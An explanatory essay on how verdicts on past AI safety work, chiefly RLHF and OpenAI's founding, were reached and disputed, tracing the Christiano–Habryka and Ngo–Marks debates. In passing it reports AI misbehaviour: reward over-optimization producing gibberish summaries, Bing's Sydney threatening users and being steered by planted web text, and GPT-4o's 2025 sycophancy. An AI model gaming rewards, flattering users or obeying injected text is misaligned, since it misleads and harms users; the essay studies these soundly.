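# When can past AI safety work be judged? How verdicts on it have changed

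## What it means to judge a past safety bet

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model toward outputs that people rate highly. In September 2020 Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), called OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) "a great look at what reward learning would look like at scale". Paul Christiano, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on RLHF, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In a comment on it that year, Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and counted that success as a harm, because he thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

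RLHF came out of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, including human extinction. For most of the 2010s, the systems that worried people in the field did not exist, so researchers and funders had to guess which work would matter once they did. A *bet* is a piece of work, a grant or the founding of an organization that someone undertakes because they expect it to make advanced AI safer. Examples include RLHF; the founding of OpenAI, together with a large grant to it in 2017; the founding of Anthropic; the first tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models; and the mathematical research on agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

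Much of the later argument about these bets concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of text. Further training turns them into assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest publicly available models. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Google develops its models at Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. The main funder of safety work outside the companies has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

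A *verdict* is a dated judgment, by a named person or body, of whether a bet helped or harmed and by how much. The name matters as much as the date, because a disagreement between two people can look like a change in opinion over time. Shah's and Habryka's remarks, made less than three years apart, may be an example. Habryka wrote that he had already been arguing for about two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI products, and Christiano still stood behind his reasons for doing the work. Possibly none of the three had changed his mind, but one side of an old disagreement could now cite a very large event as evidence.

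### From a bet to its purpose

Shah and Habryka were also judging different things, since Shah was looking at a research result and Habryka at the behaviour of two of the world's largest companies. Roughly five steps separate a bet from its purpose, and people can judge each step at a different date.

| Step | What there is to look at | Earliest date for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Output produced | A paper, a tool, a working team, a grant paid out | 2017 for the first result, 2019 for language models |
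| 2. Output adopted | Use by the people who build AI | November 2022 for ChatGPT, 2023 for most rivals |
| 3. AI systems changed | Systems built with the output, compared with similar systems built without it | Late 2022 |
| 4. Companies and governments changed | Investment, competition, staffing, rules | Early 2023 |
| 5. Chance of catastrophe changed | Nothing that anyone can observe directly | None so far |

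The *evaluation horizon* of a claim about a bet's effects is the time from the start of the bet until someone can score the claim. A bet has a separate horizon for each claim. RLHF's first horizon was months long, while its horizon for commercial adoption was more than five years. People inside a project can misjudge even short horizons. Christiano planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018, and later said the schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

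The first step is the easiest to score because the evidence often comes with the output. For its summarisation work, OpenAI had people compare each model's summaries of online posts with summaries written by humans. But the commenter nostalgebraist, in the same discussion of *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* as Shah, suspected that the judges were the people whose ratings had trained the model. If so, it is unsurprising that they liked its summaries, and a good score at this step may partly reflect how the researchers measured it.

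Evidence from later steps is more important but harder to interpret. A technique can hardly make AI systems safer by being used in them if nobody adopts it, so people often treat adoption as a stand-in for the final effect. An observable result used this way is an *intermediate outcome*. But adoption can also lead to harm. If a training method makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell, every company that adopts it adds to the benefit at step three and to the possible damage at step four. Shah could be right that the 2020 paper was good research, and Habryka could be right that the research ended up speeding up a race. Their verdicts conflict only if somebody combines them into a total, and neither remark includes the weights needed to do that.

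Nobody has observed the fifth step for any bet, because the dangerous period, if there is one, is not over. Even afterwards, it will be hard to tell whether a bet worked, because one run of history does not show what the chances were. Suppose a bet lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9 percent, which would be an enormous achievement for a single piece of work. The chance of the world coming through would rise only from 90 percent to 91, so an observer in 2100 who knew only that it came through would learn almost nothing about whether the bet worked. A catastrophe would be slightly better evidence, since its chance was 9 percent if the bet worked and 10 percent if it didn't. Any verdict on the fifth step therefore has to be argued from the earlier steps.

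Most verdicts in this field are *early verdicts*, given before anyone could observe the effects the bet was meant to produce. A careful example comes from *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the AI Alignment Forum in spring 2021. Christiano (2021) took a question there about step five: which safety research had actually reduced existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster?

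Christiano, who answered questions over April 30 and May 1, considered a more tractable question instead of estimating any change in the risk. He asked which techniques the labs that train the largest models would use if a sudden increase in computing power brought machine learning to a dangerous level right away.

His first answer was something like RLHF, with the best evaluations available, and he thought the labs' existing knowledge of such methods would help directly. He expected a moderate benefit from the discussion of debate and iterated amplification, two schemes in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to check alone. He thought experience with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, would affect how carefully the labs used it at scale. He also expected the general arguments about risk made by MIRI, Oxford's Future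 of Humanity Institute and the community around them to make staff more likely to notice signs of a deceptive model and to pause. He saw a modest chance that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, would expose a serious problem in time for people to change course. He added that the make-up of the safety teams and the governance of the labs would probably both matter a good deal, but that they were harder to trace directly to safety research.

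This is a better verdict than a bare "it helped" because it explains how each item would reduce the danger, and readers can check parts of the explanation. For instance, the claim that labs would turn to human feedback held up within two years, without any windfall. Christiano also acknowledged the weak points. He thought most safety research had mainly indirect effects, such as speeding up later and better methods, and a scenario in which the danger arrives at once leaves little time for those. He also noted that looking at the largest labs favours work that changes what such labs do.

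His answer has two further limits that he did not mention. He had spent years on the first item in his list and had left OpenAI only a few months before, so he was partly judging his own work. The thought experiment also takes the labs as they are and gives them the computing power from outside, so it leaves out anything safety research had done to make them richer, faster or more competitive, which is exactly what Habryka accused it of in 2023. The omission is fair because the question asked only for successes, but it would be a serious gap if someone read the answer as a net assessment.

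### What would have happened anyway

Judging a past safety bet means comparing what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if nobody had made the bet. Without this comparison, people usually praise or blame the bet too much.

Suppose a team publishes a safety method at the start of 2020, and another team would otherwise have published the same method at the start of 2022. The method prevents 55 serious accidents a year while in use, so by the end of 2029 it has prevented 550. Without the first team, it would have been in use for eight years and prevented 440. The first team's contribution is the difference, 110 accidents, or two years' worth. Harms are counted the same way. If the method also drew an extra $5 billion a year into a dangerous race, the team is responsible for $10 billion, not the full $50 billion.

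"Two years' worth" can mean different amounts, however, because the years may not be alike. Suppose the method prevents 10 accidents in the first year, 20 in the second, and so on up to 100 in the tenth, for the same total of 550. If the number grows because AI is used more widely each year, a two-year delay loses only the accidents prevented in 2020 and 2021, and the team's credit falls to 30. If it grows because people improve the method with practice, a method started two years late is only in its eighth year by 2029. The delay then loses the 90 and 100 accidents prevented in the ninth and tenth years of practice, and the credit is 190. Two people could therefore agree on every event and on the two-year head start, but assign credit that differs by a factor of about six.

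The objection that "someone else would have done it" rarely settles the argument. In the thread under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF must have been neutral at best if others would have done it anyway. He replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", which in his view is the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. A rival might have developed the method with different habits or less interest in how it fails, and counting how many years sooner the work was done does not capture that difference. Judging a grant also means subtracting the value of whatever else the money would have bought.

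The counterfactual also has to be the same for benefits and harms. A defender cannot claim ten years of benefits because the work was pioneering and then accept only two years of harms because it was inevitable. Habryka made a similar complaint, writing that people had played down the commercial effects of RLHF while arguing that their own work on it was unlikely to happen without them. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating the harms as avoidable and the benefits as inevitable.

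A past safety bet can be judged *ex ante*, by what people knew when they made it, or *ex post*, by what happened afterwards. The two judgments can differ, since a sensible bet can turn out badly. Someone deciding whether to trust the same researcher or funder again should care more about the ex ante judgment, while someone trying to work out how the world got to its present state needs the ex post one. Christiano's defence is largely ex ante. Around 2017, he recalled, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human ratings, and the more ambitious methods he hoped to reach all depended on doing so. Habryka's charge is ex post because it rests on ChatGPT and what followed, though he also says he saw the commercial effect coming.

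Claims like that last one are hard to settle from memory years later. Habryka recalled that Christiano had once thought such a large effect quite unlikely, because if the effect were that large, people trying to build more capable AI would already have been working on RLHF. Habryka added that he might be misremembering the details and that it might be worth checking their old comments.

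## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of the dispute between Christiano and Habryka is about what RLHF adds to a language model that simpler training would not. OpenAI's summarisation project shows how RLHF works.

### How it works

For *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, OpenAI took posts from Reddit and had a language model write several summaries of each. To get careful judgments, OpenAI hired a few contractors instead of relying on casual online workers. The contractors compared the summaries two at a time and picked the better one.

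Next, OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which summary a person would pick. The reward model gives each summary a score, r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers summary A to summary B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance. A one-point lead gives about 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives about 95 percent.

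In the last step the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Nobody has to read these summaries, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide a great deal of training. The danger is that the model drifts into strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

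training reward = r(summary) − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The two probabilities are how likely the new model and the original model are to write the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write a particular summary, the penalty is about 0.3 points.

The simpler alternative is supervised training, in which people write good answers or pick the model's best ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Both methods rely on human judgment, but RLHF also lets the model learn from its bad answers.

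### Why Christiano and his colleagues built it

Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough for very capable AI. People cannot always tell whether the result of an action is good, and an AI system might behave well until it could do something disastrous too quickly for anyone to correct. He was more interested in *scalable oversight*, methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. These methods include debate, iterated amplification, and recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's work with the help of other models trained in the same way. RLHF was a first step towards them.

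He began the work when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. As he recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he considered using judgments generated by a computer program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. In the first experiments, simulated robots and game-playing agents learned from people who compared short video clips of their behaviour. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017 and wanted to move from RLHF to debate, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. The 2020 summarisation paper refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products.

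### Yudkowsky's praise for the 2020 paper

*Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) also tested how the method fails. OpenAI weakened the penalty so the model optimised harder for the reward. The reward model's scores kept rising, since the training aimed to raise them, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries were full of repeated question marks and contained the phrase "pls halp", which the reward model apparently scored highly.

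Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and often dismissed Christiano's plans as too complicated to work, praised the summarisation paper. In the discussion under Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay on how safety researchers sped up AI, one commenter presented this as praise for RLHF. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had meant the summarisation paper, not the original 2017 work. Yudkowsky then explained that he had been happy to see researchers realise that "this breaks down if you load it too much" and measure how much, which he called unprecedented for its time and still uncommon.

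Yudkowsky was judging the output itself, the first of the five steps between a bet and its purpose. He was praising people for looking for a failure before they were forced to confront it. His remark does not show whether he thought the method would make AI safer, so it does not conflict with later criticism of RLHF.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

Meanwhile, some of Christiano's team had begun to apply the method to products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which in early 2022 produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

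A second line of work came from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning. In 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year after working on safety at DeepMind, remembers Schulman calling it a safety project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several safety researchers joined him. Another OpenAI researcher recalled telling everyone involved at the time that this was a poor reason. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and RLHF but left out the unreliable browsing.

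OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had roughly 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

### The exchange of January 2023

Christiano published his defence of RLHF less than two months after ChatGPT appeared. He mainly argued that a field makes progress by solving real problems one at a time. Most people will not care that RLHF might fail in some subtle way if nobody has built it or seen the failure, especially when their models misbehave in much cruder ways. Building RLHF also shows which problems are worth working on. He thought a good deal of older alignment research mattered only if human feedback turned out to be far too expensive. Building it also gives safety researchers practice at making things work. He worried that a safety community that avoids engineering because it might be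 useful to somebody would be unable to put its own ideas into effect.

Christiano also considered the possible harms. RLHF makes AI more useful and so more profitable, but he thought it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer and put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top 10. He compared keeping AI from doing what people want, as a way to slow it down, with opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters keep resisting them.

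Another objection was that RLHF hides problems, since it trains away behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without it, and that companies without RLHF would turn to "a thousand other hacks" rather than deeper solutions. He took most seriously the objection that the whole approach of training AI on human evaluations cannot work. He granted that this would be a powerful argument, because most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real, but he did not think anyone had shown it. Most of the arguments for failure apply only once AI is beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He thought the arguments that training will produce a deceptive model justified a probability of 50 percent but not 90.

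Habryka was "very confused" by the claim about the bottom line. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect, on top of GPT-3's, as investing about $10 billion in making AI more capable, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of that effect.

Christiano first replied that such claims add up to far too much. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3 all affected investment, and crediting each with a huge effect would explain the total many times over. Another commenter objected that counterfactual effects need not add up to the total. If a company needed both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so the two effects add up to twice the total. Christiano later made a statistical version of this point in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical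 variations) add up. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Habryka then showed how he got his number. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. $10 billion is between 8 and 20 percent of that, and he thought ChatGPT, as the biggest AI product in years, could easily account for that much. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he was probably happy to agree.

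So they roughly agreed about the money but still disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT would bring powerful AI. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go much more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does. He thought this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so that guess alone could explain the whole gap. Habryka also thought ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse, and he worried about Google and Microsoft because they were large, incautious organizations. When the user figures came out in February, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

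All these estimates, in weeks, are for the effect of ChatGPT's release. To estimate RLHF's part, one has to multiply them by RLHF's share of the product's success, then adjust for how soon somebody else would have done the same. With Habryka's figures, RLHF accounts for at least 4 to 8 weeks before the second adjustment, while with Christiano's it accounts for hardly any.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about that second correction. Christiano pointed to Schulman, who he thought would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that the work would speed up AI. As evidence, he wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano's circle, and he knew of none except Anthropic's, which former OpenAI staff had set up. He added that a year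 and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone else doing RLHF. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case.

According to Ngo's history, DeepMind built an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in 2022, but Irving led that work after leaving OpenAI. People who had entered the field out of concern about safety therefore led or helped with all three early systems of this kind. Ngo observes that they often justified their work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Each of them could have been right about that, and the group could still have made a large difference. Whether RLHF would have come soon anyway depends on whether one imagines the field without Christiano alone or without everyone who shared his reasons.

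### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT talked directly to ordinary users, that anybody could easily try it, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Habryka thought RLHF gave OpenAI much finer control, especially over the offensive or controversial remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots.

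Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning, partly on the model's own outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. From head-to-head comparisons he had seen, Christiano judged the improvement real but modest. Commenters under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed. One had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT plainly better from the first day. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models, which would make the comparison less reliable. And text-davinci-002 also learned from human feedback, since its training data included outputs that people had rated highly.

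Ngo later cited OpenAI's report that its human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. If training with human feedback helps as much as a hundredfold increase in size, it is hard to call it unimportant.

But the result does not settle this dispute. OpenAI's sentence refers simply to GPT-3, and Ngo added in brackets that this was a GPT-3 "trained with supervised fine-tuning". Without those words, the sentence compares a small model that had both supervised training and RLHF with a large one that had neither. That comparison shows that the two methods together were very effective, but it doesn't show how much RLHF added to the gain from supervised training alone, which is the only question on which Christiano and Habryka differed.

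Beth Barnes, who founded the AI-testing organization METR, also pointed out that InstructGPT had trained on the raters' judgments, so it had probably learned those particular people's tastes. Ngo first wrote that this did not change his point much. When a commenter asked why not, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He then argued instead that Christiano, in defending RLHF, should at least have discussed such a striking result from his former team. That criticism is fair, but it does not show what RLHF did for ChatGPT.

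Microsoft accidentally provided another test in February 2023, when it gave its search engine Bing a chatbot that called itself Sydney and soon insulted and threatened users. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka used this guess to argue that the next best method after RLHF produced an "economically unviable" product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly. For example, Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot did not, though neither had RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users had planted text online to steer it, a weakness that has little to do with the training method.

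A different commenter suggested that the two methods might be about equally good at producing good answers but that RLHF was better at preventing bad ones, which would fit most of the evidence. Christiano's modest difference came from comparing typical answers on similar tasks, but a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot cares at least as much about the worst answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but has said of the work on Sparrow that the unrefined models were not very compelling to talk to and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Overall, the evidence tends to support Habryka's view that RLHF made the product safer to sell, but it does not show how much less successful a more error-prone ChatGPT would have been.

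### The step that came late

In the same exchange, Christiano offered what he called the most compelling argument against the impact of his work. He had wanted RLHF early so that he could start on the methods that would follow it, but most of those methods did not work well on models of GPT-3's size and began to work only later. He wrote that he had expected debate and similar methods to get interesting with "curie-sized models" (Curie was a mid-sized version of GPT-3), but "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude".

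An error of a factor of 100 in model size matters because, if debate needed much larger models, researchers could not use the years gained by RLHF's early arrival. They could have worked on ideas that succeed at small scale until companies developed RLHF for their own reasons. Christiano drew this conclusion himself, though he still supported the work as a whole. He also said that the stronger argument for harm concerned people who cared about safety helping to train large language models, rather than RLHF.

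### Ngo and Marks in 2026

Ngo criticizes RLHF work more broadly in an August 2026 essay. He writes that Christiano, Irving and others justified RLHF by its connection to scalable oversight, but that the engineering soon became disconnected from the theory. He thinks a far-sighted person with no interest in safety would have done very little differently in the papers that led to InstructGPT. Of the methods that RLHF was meant to prepare for, he writes, "To a first approximation, this next thing never came." Anthropic instead had AI models do more and more of the judging, starting with a method that replaced much of the human feedback with model feedback.

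He calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He does not say that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to weigh effects on that scale. He objects instead to the reasoning, arguing that there are so many ways to imagine what would otherwise have happened that people who wanted to do exciting and prestigious work could always find a story in which it reduced the danger. He includes himself, and says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

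The longest reply came from Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic and so works on what was supposed to follow RLHF. Marks thought he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and agreed that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. He also agreed that many of Ngo's examples had raised the commercial value of AI and drawn in investment. But he thought *What just happened?* neglected the benefit of the work, since Ngo seemed "to take it for granted that it's near-null".

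Marks pointed to three ways in which things are better than they could be. Today's AI systems are capable of doing a great deal of damage but mostly refrain from it. They write out something like their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically, such as investigating how another AI system behaved, whereas they could have been good only at making money. He also thought RLHF had been the right place to start scientifically. Without it as a baseline, a researcher who saw debate succeed could not tell whether the debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone explained the success.

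Marks's list of benefits needs the same scrutiny as the harms. Readable reasoning comes mostly from building AI out of language models, as Marks recognises, so RLHF deserves only part of the credit. Restraint is a more direct result of RLHF and the methods that grew out of it. But another commenter pointed out that a company can hardly release a model that it cannot control. Without RLHF, then, companies might have released weaker products, or released them later, and had less money to build their successors, rather than releasing today's systems without restraint. If so, the benefit that Marks counts and the harm that Habryka counts both result from RLHF making models controllable enough to release.

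A related objection in the discussion was that companies will sooner or later fix any misbehaviour their customers can see, so safety researchers who fix it early only speed up the race. One reply was that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution. Early work could still help in that period, though probably less than the researchers would expect.

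Ngo declined to weigh the benefits of the work, because that would mean judging counterfactuals that he thinks nobody can judge reliably. He agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but put most of that down to luck. He also admitted that he did not feel able to show that an honest calculation would find more harm than good. This is consistent with a charge of self-deception, but it limits what his essay can establish about harm. Calling ChatGPT hugely accelerating is already a judgment about what would have happened without it, and the benefits need to be judged in the same way.

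His ex ante verdict also shifted during the discussion, though his ex post verdict did not. He called Yudkowsky's praise for the 2020 paper surprising and useful evidence. He wrote that it perhaps moved him a little from thinking that the work had gone wrong in a predictable way to thinking that it was "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight. Yudkowsky had mainly praised a measurement, so the shift should probably be small, but it is notable coming from RLHF's most thorough recent critic.

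Marks has an obvious interest in the answer, though he gave some evidence against his own side. He publishes less of his work than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more commercially valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who are more concerned with winning the race. Ngo also has an interest in the answer, since he has moved to mathematical research on agents and was writing partly to recruit people to it.

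### The overhang argument

Both men became less convinced by one defence of RLHF. In 2023 Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an *overhang*, which is unused potential for fast progress, such as idle computing power, that people could later take up all at once. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt once they realised what it could do. Similarly, he would much rather the first AI able to transform the world came from a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending.

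Suppose, for illustration, that an early start produces alarming AI after 2 years and dangerous AI after 6. A late start, with more computing power already available, produces alarming AI after 5 years and dangerous AI after 6.5. The late start delays dangerous AI by half a year, but it leaves only 1.5 years to study alarming systems, compared with 4 for the early start. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen in this final period. If each year of it is worth five ordinary years, the early start gives the equivalent of 22 years of work (2 + 4 × 5) and the late start 12.5 (5 + 1.5 × 5).

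The example depends on the early start slowing the passage from alarming to dangerous AI. If the early start instead causes so much excitement and investment that the passage still takes a year and a half, dangerous AI comes in the middle of year 3, and the early start is worth only 9.5. Ngo thinks something like this has happened. In the simplest picture of progress, people who start earlier get further, and each thing they build helps them build the next. An overhang argument works only if some other limit will hold progress back later. Ngo complains that the supposed limit was always whatever safety researchers had not yet found a reason to speed up.

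The best candidate was the supply of computer chips, but AI has since attracted huge amounts of capital. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would rebuild that overhang.

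Marks wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect" because AI systems might improve AI software so quickly that progress would explode without new chips. Many safety researchers now take this idea seriously. If they are right, a limit on chips would not protect anyone, and earlier software progress only brought the explosion closer.

The argument still has defenders. One reasonably replied that even an explosion in software has to run on existing chips, so it would go more slowly if it came early, when there were fewer of them. The overhang argument was always about the speed of progress at a given level of ability, not the calendar date. But another commenter answered that the explosion, if it comes, now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in spending on chips, which would make the attempt to use up the overhang about as badly timed as possible.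 A third, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, thought that a four-year delay would not have made progress much faster afterwards. Marks and Ngo have good reason to call the argument weak as a defence of what people actually did. Nobody can yet observe whether the transition to dangerous AI will be slower than it would otherwise have been.

### What RLHF does to models now

By 2023 RLHF had become the central method for refining the strongest language models, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* (2023), a survey of what can go wrong with it. The survey sorts the problems by whether they arise in the human judgments, the reward model, or the model trained against it. It recommends using RLHF as one of a wider set of safety measures.

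OpenAI ran into several of these difficulties in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, this signal overpowered the main rewards in training. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a trial preferred it. Some expert testers thought that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have delayed the release.

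OpenAI had measured this kind of failure in 2020, when over-optimized summaries scored well with the reward model and badly with people. Asking people was enough to reveal that problem. More worryingly, the people in the 2025 trial liked the worse model. This is much closer to the difficulty Christiano meant when he said that evaluating consequences is hard, and more ratings of the same kind would not have solved it. It also weakens his reply that RLHF does not hide problems, because the training made the model more pleasing in a way that kept people from objecting.

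RLHF is no longer the main way developers refine models, as it was in 2023. AI models now supply much of the feedback that once came from people. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, developers have also put a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. As a result, RLHF contributes less to what the newest models can do than it did to the success of the first chatbots. Human preferences still shape how an assistant talks to people and what it refuses to do.

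### What can be scored by now

Christiano's original technical claim was right, since by 2020 his team had shown that training on expensive human judgments worked on language models. His forecast for debate was wrong, and he had said so by early 2023. Ngo's claim that the next step never came is harder to judge. AI systems now help evaluate other AI systems' work, which was part of the plan. But companies mostly use them to save human effort, and people still have no dependable way to check work that is beyond their own abilities.

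An experiment could still better answer the argument about supervised training. Researchers could take a base model from 2022, train one copy on the best conversations people could write and another with RLHF, and have fresh raters compare the copies' worst answers as well as their typical ones. This would be cheap by today's standards and would settle how much better RLHF made the model, but not how many fewer people would have used the supervised version.

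Habryka's test of whether others would have invented RLHF anyway cannot be made to work. Many companies with no tie to Christiano's circle, including Meta, adopted the method in 2023, but by then ChatGPT had shown everyone that it was commercially valuable. ChatGPT made the question important, but it also meant that later adoption could not show whether these companies would have invented RLHF on their own.

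There is no longer serious doubt that ChatGPT sped up AI progress, which Christiano accepted from the start. The estimates of how much, 1 to 4 weeks and 8 to 16 weeks, are as far apart as they were in 2023. Choosing between them would require knowing when powerful AI would have arrived without ChatGPT, and later growth in investment can't show that.

The value of this work also depends on Christiano's own condition, that training on human evaluations, with improvements, can keep AI under control somewhat beyond human level. If it can, learning early how to do it may have been worth the loss of a few weeks. If it cannot, most of the benefit disappears, and the weeks are still lost. This can be known only from experience with systems more capable than the people who evaluate them.

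## The founding of OpenAI and the 2017 Open Philanthropy grant

OpenAI developed RLHF and released ChatGPT, though Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much the method had added to the product. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 was also a safety bet, as was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted it fifteen months later. The founders were betting that the world would be safer if Google had a strong rival, while Open Philanthropy was betting that it could influence an existing laboratory. Either bet could succeed while the other failed, though critics sometimes treat the two as a single mistake.

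### Why the founders wanted a rival to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he suggested, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". His message is the earliest in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that draws on documents from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to him.

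Under the plan Altman had by June, a nonprofit would own the technology, safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people would decide hard questions about its use. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money later paid for Open Philanthropy's grant. By November he was proposing a smaller board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who was about to leave Google, with two outsiders to be added later.

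Musk was frightened of Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 he told his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that it was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

If AI was coming anyway, the founders could worry less about causing it and more about who would control it. But a laboratory strong enough to counterbalance Google would also give Google a reason to hurry. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from OpenAI's early years, argued that a close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. Since the founders hoped for a second strong laboratory and their critics feared one, its appearance could not show who was right.

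### Alexander's objection

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 and promised to spread AI's benefits as widely as possible. Six days later, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that publishing AI designs openly could lead to human extinction. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral is faster because he skips the testing, so the best hope is that all the strongest researchers join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the AI without testing it.

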